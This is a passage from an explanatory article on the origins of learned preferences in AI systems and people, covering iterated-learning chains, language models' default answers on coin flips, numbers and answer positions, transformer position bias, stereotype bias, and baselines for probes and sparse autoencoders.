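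The result also depends on what counts as learning a task. When Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached a share of its own best score, instead of a fixed 80 per cent, the correlations dropped substantially. They suggest that a weak model can reach that share of its low best score early without being able to do the task. They also ranked every task a model never learned joint last. Tasks too hard for every model therefore raise the correlations, although nobody observed an order among them.

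All ten models are transformers that learned to predict text by gradient descent, so the order could still come from this shared method.

### A learner that skips the usual order

Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, tested a much more unusual learner. In one experiment, it had to learn a rule that uses weighted sums to turn one list of numbers into another. Such a rule can be split into independent components, some of which affect the result more than others. Ordinary networks trained by gradient descent learn the strongest components first.

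Rabinowitz compared these networks with a *meta-learner*, a network trained on many problems of the same kind until it can solve a new one from a few examples. It solves the new problem using its internal memory, without changing its weights. Each training problem consisted of 20 examples. The table shows how many times as long each learner needed for the harder part of a task as for the easier part.

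| Task | Comparison | Ordinary learner | Meta-learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a rule of weighted sums | A component 50 times weaker than another | 9 | 1.05 |
| Find a curve made of five waves | The fastest wave and the slowest | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| Learn the right action in five situations | The last situation learned and the first | About 400 | 4.3 |

The two learners also used different network designs, which could have explained the results in the first two tasks. But when Rabinowitz trained a network with the meta-learner's design on a single problem, it learned in the usual order. The difference must therefore have come from the meta-learner's earlier practice.

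In the third task, much of the ordinary learner's delay came from selective feedback. What it learned in one situation affected its choices in the others, so it stopped trying the actions it needed to discover there. With a separate network for each situation, the last situation took only about twice as long to learn as the first.

The usual order therefore depends on the learner as well as the problems. A Bayesian learner that knew what kind of problem to expect also learned all the components of the weighted-sum rule together. The ten language models might likewise agree because they learn the same way. To test this, researchers would need a learner that differs from these models as much as the meta-learner differs from an ordinary network.

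Gradient descent also trained the meta-learner, and in two of the three tasks this training went through stages similar to an ordinary learner's. For example, early on it could find only the slow waves in a new curve. In the third task, weighted sums, however, it became good at the weak components first.

### Four runs of AlphaZero

Researchers can also change only the random seed to see how much the rest of the set-up leaves to chance. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) compared runs of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns chess by playing against itself. The table shows the probabilities, in per cent, that four separately trained networks gave to Black's possible third moves in the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening.

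| Black's third move | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5 | 92.8 | 88.9 | 7.7 |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 85.8 |
| Bishop to c5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

According to McGrath and colleagues, there is no major difference between the knight move and the pawn move in chess theory, yet each network strongly preferred one of them. Anyone who examined only one run could easily have mistaken its preference for a fact about chess. AlphaZero produces its own training games, so a small early lead for one move may have reinforced itself.

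Four runs are enough to show that the preference varies, but four matching runs would not be enough to show that it is fixed. If each run picked one of two equally good moves at random, all four would agree one time in eight (2 × ½⁴), while ten runs would all agree one time in 512.

Other results were more stable. When McGrath and colleagues repeated their analysis on a second run, the network developed its internal representations of chess concepts in much the same way. All four networks nearly ruled out the bishop move, though this agreement could come from the game or from AlphaZero's design.

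Humans are a very different kind of learner from AlphaZero, but both play chess. In recorded games from before 1800, nearly everyone playing White opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, so first moves were about as varied as an even choice between 1.3 moves. By the end of the twentieth century, this figure had risen to 3.7. AlphaZero instead narrowed its choices, from an even choice among all 20 legal moves to the equivalent of seven or eight. Both came to favour advancing the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, but playing the same game did not lead them to discover their openings in the same way.

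### Changing the domain

The reverse test keeps the learner and changes the domain. Rabinowitz trained one meta-learner only on curves made of the three fastest of five waves. It did not fit the slower waves in new curves at all, although ordinary networks learn those most easily. A meta-learner of the same design trained on all five waves learned the slower ones without difficulty, so the first one's failure came from its training curves.

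Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, explain why practice has this effect. Training a network to predict well across many problems pushes it towards Bayesian predictions, with a prior that matches those problems. In their example, the network has to predict the length of insects from a new species. The average lengths of species vary around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individual insects vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. After seeing insects of 16, 12 and 15 cm, which add up to 43 cm, the best prediction is

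(10/9 + 43/4) / (1/9 + 3/4) ≈ 13.8 cm.

If the network had instead been trained on species that average 20 cm, the best prediction would be 15.1 cm. Even if the two networks had the same design and were given the same three insects, their predictions could differ by 1.3 cm because of their earlier training. After 100 insects, the difference would be less than half a millimetre.

This test works best when the experimenter changes only one feature of the domain. If the new domain differs in many ways, a changed preference doesn't show which difference caused it.

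### More data and shuffled labels

To test whether a preference fades with more data, researchers can train new copies of a learner on, say, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 examples and plot the preference against the number of examples. They also need to control the number of training steps separately, because training longer on the same examples can change a preference too.

A plot of probabilities can hide a steady decline. In the earlier example, the starting odds were 99 to 1 and each observation favoured the other hypothesis by 1.01 to 1. After 100 observations, the odds are still about 37 to 1, so the probability has fallen only from 99 to 97.3 per cent, which looks nearly flat on a plot. Log-odds are easier to interpret because they fall by the same amount with each observation here, so the decline is a straight line.

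A flat line can mean that the data don't settle the question, as with the red circles and blue squares, or that learners get the preference from the data, as with annotators who like long answers. Researchers can tell these cases apart by starting several learners with different preferences. The learners should become more alike if the preference comes from the data, but can keep their differences if the data don't settle the question. The plot still covers only the amounts of data tested, and a preference can grow at first and reverse later, as in the singular learning theory example.

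Shuffling labels means randomly reassigning the training labels among the examples. The inputs and the number of each label stay the same, but the labels no longer depend on the inputs. Suppose a training set contains 100 examples, all red circles or blue squares, and 80 of them are labelled A. After shuffling, about 80 per cent of the circles and about 80 per cent of the squares are labelled A. If a learner trained on these labels calls a red square A, it has probably just learned that A is common.

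McGrath and colleagues used a similar control when testing whether AlphaZero's network represents a chess concept. They tried to predict the concept's value from the network's internal activity, then repeated the procedure with random numbers in place of the concept. This checks whether a successful prediction reflects the concept rather than the predictor's ability to fit arbitrary numbers. An untrained network is another useful baseline.

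Random labels also change the course of training. Rabinowitz cites a finding by Arpit and colleagues (2017) that networks learn examples with random labels later than correctly labelled ones. If both networks train for the same number of steps, the one with shuffled labels may still be memorising its examples when the other has nearly finished. A difference between the two networks could then come from when training stopped.

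### Changing the question

Researchers who can't retrain a model can still test it by removing the information that should decide the answer, for example by showing it four answer options without the question. If it keeps choosing the same option, the question can't be the reason. But a question with a part missing may be unlike anything in training, so the model's response may not be the default it uses for ordinary questions that are hard to decide.

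Reordering the options separates a preference for content from a preference for position. Suppose a model chooses answer X 80 per cent of the time when X comes first and 40 per cent when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, it chooses X 60 per cent of the time, a modest preference for X. The other answer is chosen 60 per cent of the time when it comes first, so the model chooses the first answer 70 per cent of the time on average. With four options, four rotations put each option in every position once, but they don't test all 24 orders.

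Similarly, researchers can swap the names of two options, A and B, without changing their order. But none of these changes shows where a preference comes from. A model might favour the first option because of its design or because the first option was more often correct in its training data.

### Teaching each learner from the last one's answers

*Iterated learning* makes a weak prior easier to see by applying it repeatedly. One learner sees some data, forms a hypothesis and produces new data from it. A second learner sees only these new data and produces data for a third in the same way. Researchers can use a different person at each step, or ask the same model again and show it only the latest data.

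Suppose that each learner estimates how often a coin lands heads. Its prior for this rate θ is a Beta(5,5) distribution, which is proportional to θ⁴(1 − θ)⁴ and centred on 0.5. After seeing h heads in ten flips, its expected rate is (5 + h)/20. If the previous learner's rate was θ, the new learner sees 10θ heads on average, so the expected rate in the next generation is

(5 + 10θ)/20 = 0.25 + θ/2.

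A chain that starts at 0.9 is expected to move to 0.7, then 0.6, then 0.55. Each generation halves the distance to 0.5.

If each learner saw 90 flips instead of ten, the distance would shrink by a tenth each generation, and the expected rate after three generations would still be 0.79. More data per learner slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends. The same kind of model can describe people learning which of two plural endings to use, as in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*.

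*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) credits Griffiths and Kalish (2007) with the proof that such chains converge to the prior. The main step is short. Suppose that a learner's hypothesis h follows the prior p(h), and that it produces data d with probability p(d | h). If the next learner draws its hypothesis h′ from the posterior, the probability of h′ is

Σ_d p(h′ | d) Σ_h p(d | h) p(h) = Σ_d p(h′ | d) p(d) = p(h′).

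A chain that has reached the prior therefore stays there. If it can also move between any two hypotheses, possibly in several steps, it approaches the prior from any starting point.

The distribution over many chains converges, but the individual learners in the coin example never settle on 0.5. Their rates keep varying around it with a standard deviation of 0.15, the same as the prior's.

### When a chain does not end at the prior

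The proof requires all learners to have the same prior and a correct model of how hypotheses produce data. Each learner must also draw its hypothesis at random from its posterior. If learners always pick the most probable hypothesis instead, the chain can converge to a distribution other than the prior.

Suppose a coin is either X, which lands heads 55 per cent of the time, or Y, which lands tails 55 per cent of the time. Each learner gives X a prior probability of 0.6 and sees one flip. Even after tails, X remains more probable, because 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 and 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22. Learners that pick the most probable coin therefore always choose X, while learners that sample from the posterior choose it 60 per cent of the time in the long run.

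If each coin lands on its favoured side 90 per cent of the time, the most probable coin is X after heads and Y after tails. Learners that pick the most probable coin will then choose each coin half of the time in the long run. These chains end at 100 or 50 per cent, depending on how informative the data are, although the prior is 60 per cent in both cases.

If learners reported the average of their posterior, the chain in the Beta(5,5) example would still be centred on 0.5, but its standard deviation would be 0.09 instead of 0.15, making the prior look stronger than it is. According to *Neutral evolution* (2011), Reali and Griffiths used such learners to connect iterated learning with *neutral evolution*, in which variants become common or rare by chance rather than because of any advantage.

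### Chains of people and language models

Researchers ran chains with people long before they applied the method to language models. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated learning*, cite experiments that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett published in 1932. His participants reproduced material from memory, and the next participants then worked from those reproductions. The reproductions seemed to drift towards what the participants already expected.

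Kalish and colleagues taught people how one quantity depended on another, then tested what they had learned. Each person's answers became the training examples for the next person in a chain. The relationship became a rising straight line within one to four generations, whatever it had been at the start.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied the method to GPT-4, running 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task. In the coin task, they told the model the results of ten flips and asked how many heads to expect in another 100. They then used its answer to simulate ten new flips for the next round. Most chains ended close to 0 or 100 per cent heads, similar to the results of earlier experiments with people.

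It would be odd for a model to expect almost every coin to be completely biased, and Cui and Yu (2025) offer another explanation in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*. A model with no prior at all might repeat the observed proportion, predicting 70 heads in 100 flips after seeing seven in ten. By chance, one of the simulated rounds will eventually contain only heads or only tails. The model then predicts the same result for every future flip, so the chain can never leave that point.

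Such a chain does not drift up or down on average, so one that starts with seven heads in ten will end at all heads 70 per cent of the time and at all tails 30 per cent of the time. Chains that start around one half will end at each extreme equally often, which Cui and Yu call a "false prior". Much of this effect appears within 12 rounds. The average of θ(1 − θ), which is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0 at either extreme, falls by a tenth in each round and so by 72 per cent over 12.

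Cui and Yu therefore suggest starting chains from different values. A chain that ends at the prior should end with the same distribution every time, whereas the endings of a chain that repeats proportions depend on where it starts. They tried this with six models, though not with the original GPT-4:

- GPT-4o mini's endings depended on the start, much as the explanation predicts.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B ended with the same distribution from every start. The two Claude models were centred on 50 per cent heads, and Llama leaned towards tails.
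- GPT-4o ended close to all heads from every start, because it avoided predicting zero heads. Its chains could leave one extreme but not the other. Gemma 2 2B showed the opposite pattern.

Chains that end in different places are evidence against sampling from a posterior, but GPT-4o's results show that identical endings do not prove that a chain has found the prior. Its chains ended in the same place from every start, yet Cui and Yu do not think the model's prior was that all coins land heads.

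Other tasks give more reason to trust the method. When researchers told all six models a man's current age and asked how long he would live, the models ended with similar distributions wherever they started. A model that picked the lifespan under which his current age was most likely would have predicted immediate death, and none did. Zhu and Griffiths also used the priors they recovered to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions about causes. Those predictions were better than ones based on a uniform prior on three of four measures, although some of the differences were small (such as a correlation of 0.86 against 0.85).

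Later work suggests that drift does not require Bayesian learners. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites a 2019 finding by Ferdinand and colleagues that gradient-trained learners show similar dynamics. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* describes a comparable effect in loops of language and image models, and likens it to the drift in human chains. The mathematical guarantee does not automatically extend to these systems, so the outputs they end on show what repeated transmission favours but may not reveal each model's prior.

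### The same prior from different histories

Even a chain that ends exactly at the prior doesn't show where the prior came from. One learner might have a Beta(5,5) prior built into its design. Another might have started with a uniform prior, Beta(1,1), and reached Beta(5,5) after seeing four heads and four tails in earlier training. The two would respond identically to any further flips, so no chain could distinguish them.

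The same uncertainty affects the human experiments. *Homogeneity of Memory Errors in Abstract Visual Pattern Recall* suggests two ways a chain could favour straight lines. People may find them easier to learn, so they survive transmission while other relationships get lost. Or people may guess a straight line when they can't remember the relationship. Neither explanation settles whether the tendency comes from human minds in general or from experience of a world in which many quantities rise together.

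Research on language evolution faces a similar dispute. In simulations, structured languages emerge as each generation learns from the one before. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* discusses the objection that this structure was built into the simulated learners. One reason to doubt the objection is that the results also depend on how much data each generation passes on, which is a feature of the transmission, not the learner.

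Researchers have to combine chains with the other tests to trace a prior to its source. Meta-learners are useful here because the experimenter chooses all the problems they practise on. If one network had practised on insect species averaging 10 cm and another of the same design on species averaging 20 cm, and both sampled from their posteriors, each network's chain should drift towards the average it practised on. The difference between the chains' final values would then come from the practice problems.

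## What do language models answer when the question gives them nothing to go on?

Pretraining produces a *base model*, which predicts the next *token* (a word or part of a word). *Instruction tuning* and other later training turn it into a chat model that follows requests. A request to toss a coin or pick a number has no best answer, so the response shows the model's default. Comparing base and chat models can help show where that default comes from.

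### Coins and random numbers

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on 50 prompts like "I flipped a coin and it landed on". It measured the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly instead of sampling answers. Every model gave heads the higher probability. Stating how often the coin lands heads had little effect on the base models, which still gave heads about 60 to 80 per cent. The tuned versions did slightly better, especially when the stated figure was 0 or 100 per cent. In the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 12 billion weights, larger models did no better.

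Newer chat models don't all favour heads. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven of them to simulate a fair toss, 50 times in each of four languages, with reasoning switched off. In English, GPT 5.1 answered heads 84 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always answered tails. In French, Claude answered heads 90 per cent of the time. Qwen 3.6 Plus gave 32 per cent heads in English, 74 in Chinese, 46 in French and 28 in Spanish. Fifty fair tosses give between 36 and 64 per cent heads about 97 per cent of the time, so chance cannot explain most of these figures, and the coin cannot explain the differences between languages because it is fair in all of them.

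In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the probability that open models give to each whole number from 1 to N. The table shows how far five of these models were from an even spread over 1 to 30, measured as the share of probability that would have to move to make the spread even. The largest possible distance is 0.967.

| Model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Favourite number, base | Favourite number, tuned |
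|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |

In all 15 pairs that Ansari could compare, the tuned model's answers were further from an even spread than the base model's. Tuned Gemma gives 17 a probability above 99.9 per cent. Tuning also made models avoid multiples of 10. For numbers up to 100, base models chose these about 92 per cent as often as they would under an even spread, while tuned models almost never chose them. Base models already chose 1 and N less often than other numbers, and tuned models almost never chose either.

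The favourite number is fairly consistent across set-ups only for small ranges. Between 1 and 10, it was 7 in 28 of 33 tuned set-ups. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 chose 7 about 80 per cent of the time. People also favour 7, but less strongly. Ansari cites surveys in which 28 per cent of 1,770 people chose it from the digits 0 to 9. For the larger ranges, no number was the favourite in more than 42 per cent of tuned set-ups. Tuning therefore seems to make models concentrate on one answer without determining which one.

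This comparison is weaker because the base models' prompts included two worked examples, with the answers 4 and 9, while the tuned models' prompts included none. Even a few examples can change a model's answers considerably, as the coin experiments below show.

Models show the same mixture of shared and individual preferences when choosing words. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), nearly all models favoured "1" over "0", but Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred "sun" to "moon" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred "moon". *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), which examines tests of social bias, found that explicitly instructing models to answer randomly changed little, and that models claiming to choose at random often kept picking the same target.

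These defaults show no sign of disappearing as models improve. Zheng and colleagues even found that the models people rated more highly gave less random answers. But each of their seven models came from a different developer, so the pattern could reflect differences in training methods rather than capability.

### Does evidence in the prompt remove the default?

Gupta and colleagues also put sequences of past flips in the prompt. Three flips brought the models' forecasts much closer to the coin's true rate, but the forecasts still did not fully match it after 100 flips.

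To see how the models updated their forecasts, the experimenters used a sequence of 100 flips in which the chance of heads fell from 75 to 25 per cent halfway through. They compared the models' forecasts with those of a Bayesian learner that keeps a count for heads, α, and a count for tails, β. After each flip, the learner multiplies both counts by a number γ and adds 1 to the count for the side that came up. Its forecast for heads is α/(α + β). If γ is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. If γ is smaller, old flips gradually lose their influence.

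After many flips, the latest one has a weight of 1 − γ in the forecast. The last column gives the standard deviation of the forecasts this rule would produce for a fair coin.

| Model | Best-fitting γ | Weight of the latest flip | Spread of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 12% | 13 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.47 | 53% | 30 points |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 51% | 29 points |
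| Gemma 2 2B, tuned | 0.31 | 69% | 36 points |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 31% | 21 points |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 0.91 | 9% | 11 points |

Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the models' errors to poor priors rather than faulty updating, but their fitted values suggest otherwise for long sequences. In base Llama, the starting counts shrink to less than 0.2 per cent of their original size after 50 flips, so the preference for heads should be gone. The forecasts would still miss the true rate because the model forgets earlier flips. For a fair coin, the forecasts of an ordinary Bayesian learner, which does not forget, would have a spread of only about 5 points after 100 flips, and the spread would keep falling.

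Forgetting earlier flips is useful when a coin's bias changes halfway through, so the models might forget less if the bias stayed the same. Evidence in a prompt can override the default but does not change the model's weights, so a new conversation without the flips starts from the same default.

### The first option, the last option and "yes"

When models choose from a list, many favour or avoid certain positions. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) asked a Qwen model to pick the best of several images for each of 300 prompts. When asked only for its choice, without a ranking, the model picked the first image 44.8 per cent of the time, against 27.8 per cent for a judge with no position preference. A preference for the letter A cannot explain this, because the model still picked the first image 51.8 per cent of the time in a separate test where arbitrary codes replaced the letters A to D.

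Other models have the opposite preference. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) removed the questions from a legal multiple-choice test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of the four options about 9 per cent of the time, whether the labels were Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), reasoning models that judged pairs of answers favoured the second, though position affected them less on factual questions.

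Some position effects have shrunk. On the video questions in *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), weaker models chose the first option too often, but the strongest did not. Models still chose the last option too rarely in 21 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, though for two frontier models on one benchmark the shortfall was only 1.6 and 0.6 points. The options were always lettered in alphabetical order, so the effect of an option's position cannot be separated from the effect of its letter.

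Language models also place correct answers unevenly when they write multiple-choice questions themselves. According to *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to put it at B. Almost all the models put it at D too rarely. When the options had no letters, the correct answer shifted towards the first position.

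A "yes" to a yes-or-no question does not always mean agreement. People tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) puts this effect at around 10 per cent. The paper criticises an earlier test of language models for adding phrases such as "don't you agree", because they make it unclear what a "yes" agrees with.

### Why a transformer might favour the beginning

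One explanation for position effects is the design of the transformer. Its layers use *attention*, which rebuilds each token's representation as a weighted average of the representations of the tokens it can access. A *causal mask* blocks access to later tokens, because the model could otherwise copy the next token instead of predicting it. The first token can therefore access only itself, while the last can access every token.

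Suppose a text has three tokens, and each gives equal weight to itself and every token before it. After one layer, the third token's representation contains equal shares of all three tokens, and the second token's is half made up of the first. In the second layer, the third token averages all three representations, so the first token's share of the result is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 61 per cent.

| Layers | Share of first token | Share of second token | Share of third token |
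|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that if the weights stay bounded, the first token's share approaches 100 per cent as layers are added, whatever the text contains. Their proof covers networks made only of attention layers. Real transformers also carry each token's own representation past every layer, which should slow the shift toward the first token.

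Many transformers also give nearby tokens more weight, which counteracts the bias towards early tokens. If attention falls by a factor of e^(−m) with each token of distance, the greatest influence after t layers comes from about t/(e^m − 1) tokens back. With m = 0.1, that is about 95 tokens back after 10 layers and 190 after 20. The point of greatest influence therefore moves towards the beginning as depth increases and towards the end as the decay gets stronger.

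Wu and colleagues tested this on small networks. Each sequence contained eight labelled items, followed by a new item whose label the network had to find by matching it to an earlier one. During training, the match was equally likely to be in any position. In the test, two positions held identical items, so only position could favour one label over the other. The networks tended to choose the label of the earlier item, and this tendency was stronger in networks with more layers. Since the training data favoured no position, the preference came from the networks' design.

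Large language models often show a different pattern, called *lost in the middle*, in which they find information best at the beginning or end of a long text. Wu and colleagues reproduced this only in networks with explicit information about position, and only when the match in training was always first or last, so the design alone did not produce it.

### Why a recall task might do the same

In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 nouns, using tasks from research on human memory.

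- In *free recall*, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order. The training answers were in random order, yet the models learned to start with the first items.
- In *running span*, it had to repeat only the last one to seven items. The models recalled items better the closer they were to the end.
- With both tasks together, the GPT-2 models recalled the beginning and end better than the middle. Llama recalled almost everything, but tended to start from either end of the list.

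The preference for the end therefore came from the task, but the preference for the beginning is harder to explain, because free recall treats all positions alike. When Salvatore and colleagues gave the same task to a recurrent network, which reads one item at a time, it also started from the beginning. T5, whose encoder reads the list in both directions, was about equally likely to start anywhere.

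These results suggest that the preference depends on both the learner and the domain. The T5 results show that having to recall everything is not enough to create a preference for the beginning. Reading in order is not enough either, since the same GPT-2 models came to favour the end on running span. The recurrent network has no masked attention, so the broader cause may be reading in one direction, which masking is one way to enforce.

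Training one model on ordinary text and another on the same text in reverse word order would help decide between the explanations. If reading order causes the early preference, the second model should favour the original endings, which come first in its training text. If the preference comes from where people put important information, the second model should still favour the original beginnings.

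Neither account explains the preferences among answer options very well. The models in those tests probably all use causal masks, yet some favoured the first option and others avoided it. Differences in training are a more likely cause.

### Do some biases follow from predicting human text?

Word frequency is the simplest case of a preference that comes from the training task. Without any context, a model minimises its expected prediction error by giving each word the probability with which it occurs. *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) splits a prediction into two factors:

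p(word | context) ∝ e^(context score) × e^b.

If b is the logarithm of the word's frequency, a word 1,000 times as common as another starts with a 1,000-to-1 advantage, which the context has to overcome. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that parameters near the output of two early models, BERT and GPT-2, track word frequency. Any learner that predicts text well needs this preference, and more text makes it more accurate instead of weakening it. It may also contribute to the bias towards heads. Gupta and colleagues note that "tails" was too rare in some models' data to get its own token.

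Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, extends this reasoning to harmful biases. A language model is trained to match the distribution of human text, which reflects what its writers think, including their stereotypes. Resnik gives three statements that are statistically true of nurses in America: they work in healthcare, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of the word's meaning, the second is a harmless fact, and the third would be an unacceptable basis for guessing that a woman at a party is a nurse. Training a model to predict text rewards it for learning all three but does not teach it to treat them differently.

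In pretraining, a stereotype that helps predict the text is a correct answer to the training task, so a better learner or more of the same text would not remove it.

Resnik also claims that later training cannot solve the problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because a model that moves too far can lose much of what it has learned. Human feedback also adds the biases of a smaller group of people. Resnik cites Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained this way produced positive stereotypes about African Americans but remained biased against speakers of their dialect.

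The number experiments show that later training can change a default almost completely. Base Gemma chose 17 slightly less often than it would have if it picked numbers uniformly, while tuned Gemma chose it almost every time. A penalty on average change still allows large changes on particular questions. Here tuning made the default much stronger, which nobody would have expected from next-word prediction alone.

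A model's choice of number is much easier to change than a stereotype that affects many kinds of judgement, so this does not refute Resnik. But the goal of pretraining does not settle whether later training can remove a harmful bias. Researchers could test this by running Hofmann and colleagues' dialect experiment on matched base and tuned models, as Ansari did with numbers.

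## What can be inferred about what a system has learned?

We can credit tuned Gemma's preference for the number 17 to tuning only because Ansari also tested the base model, which lacked it. Many claims about learning come without such a comparison. An observer notices that a system prefers one option, or finds a pattern in its internal activity, and concludes that the system learned it. The strength of this evidence is a likelihood ratio:

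P(observation | the system learned it) / P(observation | it did not).

Estimating the denominator requires a *baseline*, the result of the same test when the learning in question has not taken place. If the system would have produced the pattern without that learning, the ratio is close to 1, so even a striking pattern is hardly any evidence of learning.

### Probes and control tasks

When a network processes a text, its units produce numbers called *activations*. Researchers often study them with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations alone. A probe's success at telling nouns from verbs does not prove that the network has learned grammar, because the probe may have learned the distinction during its own training. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" as a verb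 wherever it occurs, without using information about the word's role in the sentence.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to test whether a probe's accuracy comes from the network or from the probe itself. Researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "walk" might always be tagged as an adjective, and train the same kind of probe to predict these tags. The network had no reason to learn the tags, so success on this *control task* should come from the probe. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than probes with extra layers, at similar accuracy.

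Low selectivity leaves open whether the network has the property, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method reached about 94 per cent accuracy on parts of speech and 74 per cent on a control task that gives each word a random tag. By this measure it was the least selective method tested, although another comparison in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that activations contain nothing relevant to a random task. Activations can identify the word, for instance, and that is enough to determine its tag.

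Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the best model for a control task just memorises each word's tag. The control task always gives "love" the same tag, although in real English it can be a noun or a verb.

A control is more informative if it preserves the shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to a right answer when the experimenters inserted them elsewhere. Earlier states worked more often than later ones, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. The experimenters therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes scored higher than their controls. The average margin was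 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

These controls help separate what the probe learned from what the activations contain. They don't show that the network learned the information in its activations, because some of it was already in the input.

### The same analysis on random networks

Researchers can check whether a finding reflects what a network has learned by repeating the whole analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that seemed to respond to the emotional content. If each of 10,000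 tests has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, about 500 will give one.

Correcting for the number of tests is not enough for neural networks, because even a random network can contain real information about its input. The paper instead compares a trained network's score with the scores of B networks that have the same design but random weights. If k of them score at least as high, the p-value is

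p = (1 + k) / (1 + B).

If three of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none match, p is about 0.01.

The paper applied this test to three kinds of probe:

- **Sentiment.** Probes predicted whether film reviews were positive from the activations of BERT. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the same layer in the random networks.
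- **Parts of speech.** Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.
- **Location.** Probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names in a small Pythia model. The final layers did significantly better than random ones, although much of the information was already present before the first layer.

Untrained networks with random weights do well on sentiment because they still represent different words by different numbers. A probe trained on labelled reviews can learn that the numbers for "excellent" go with praise, but that link comes from the probe's training labels.

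The location test supports a narrower conclusion than the other two because the experimenters randomised the layers but kept the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. These embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in coordinates. Training may have put geography into them, or the probe may have learned that places with "San" in their names are often in the Americas, which it could also learn from random embeddings. To separate these explanations, the experimenters would have to randomise the embeddings too.

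### Sparse autoencoders

A probe looks for a property that researchers have chosen in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for patterns without being told what to find. It approximates a list of activations h by a weighted sum of learned directions,

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …,

in which most of the weights z are zero for any given input. Training minimises the error ‖h − ĥ‖² while keeping the number of active directions small. Researchers call these directions *features* and hope that each corresponds to a concept. To label them, they ask a language model to describe the texts in which a feature is active, then test whether the description can predict where else it is active.

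Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high interpretability scores show that a network has learned the concepts. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. In a further control, they replaced the embeddings with fresh noise at every token, so that a repeated word had a different embedding each time.

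In the largest model, descriptions of features from the trained and random networks scored about equally well, while the noise control scored close to chance. Descriptions of the random networks' features scored relatively poorly in the smallest model, but the gap narrowed as model size increased.

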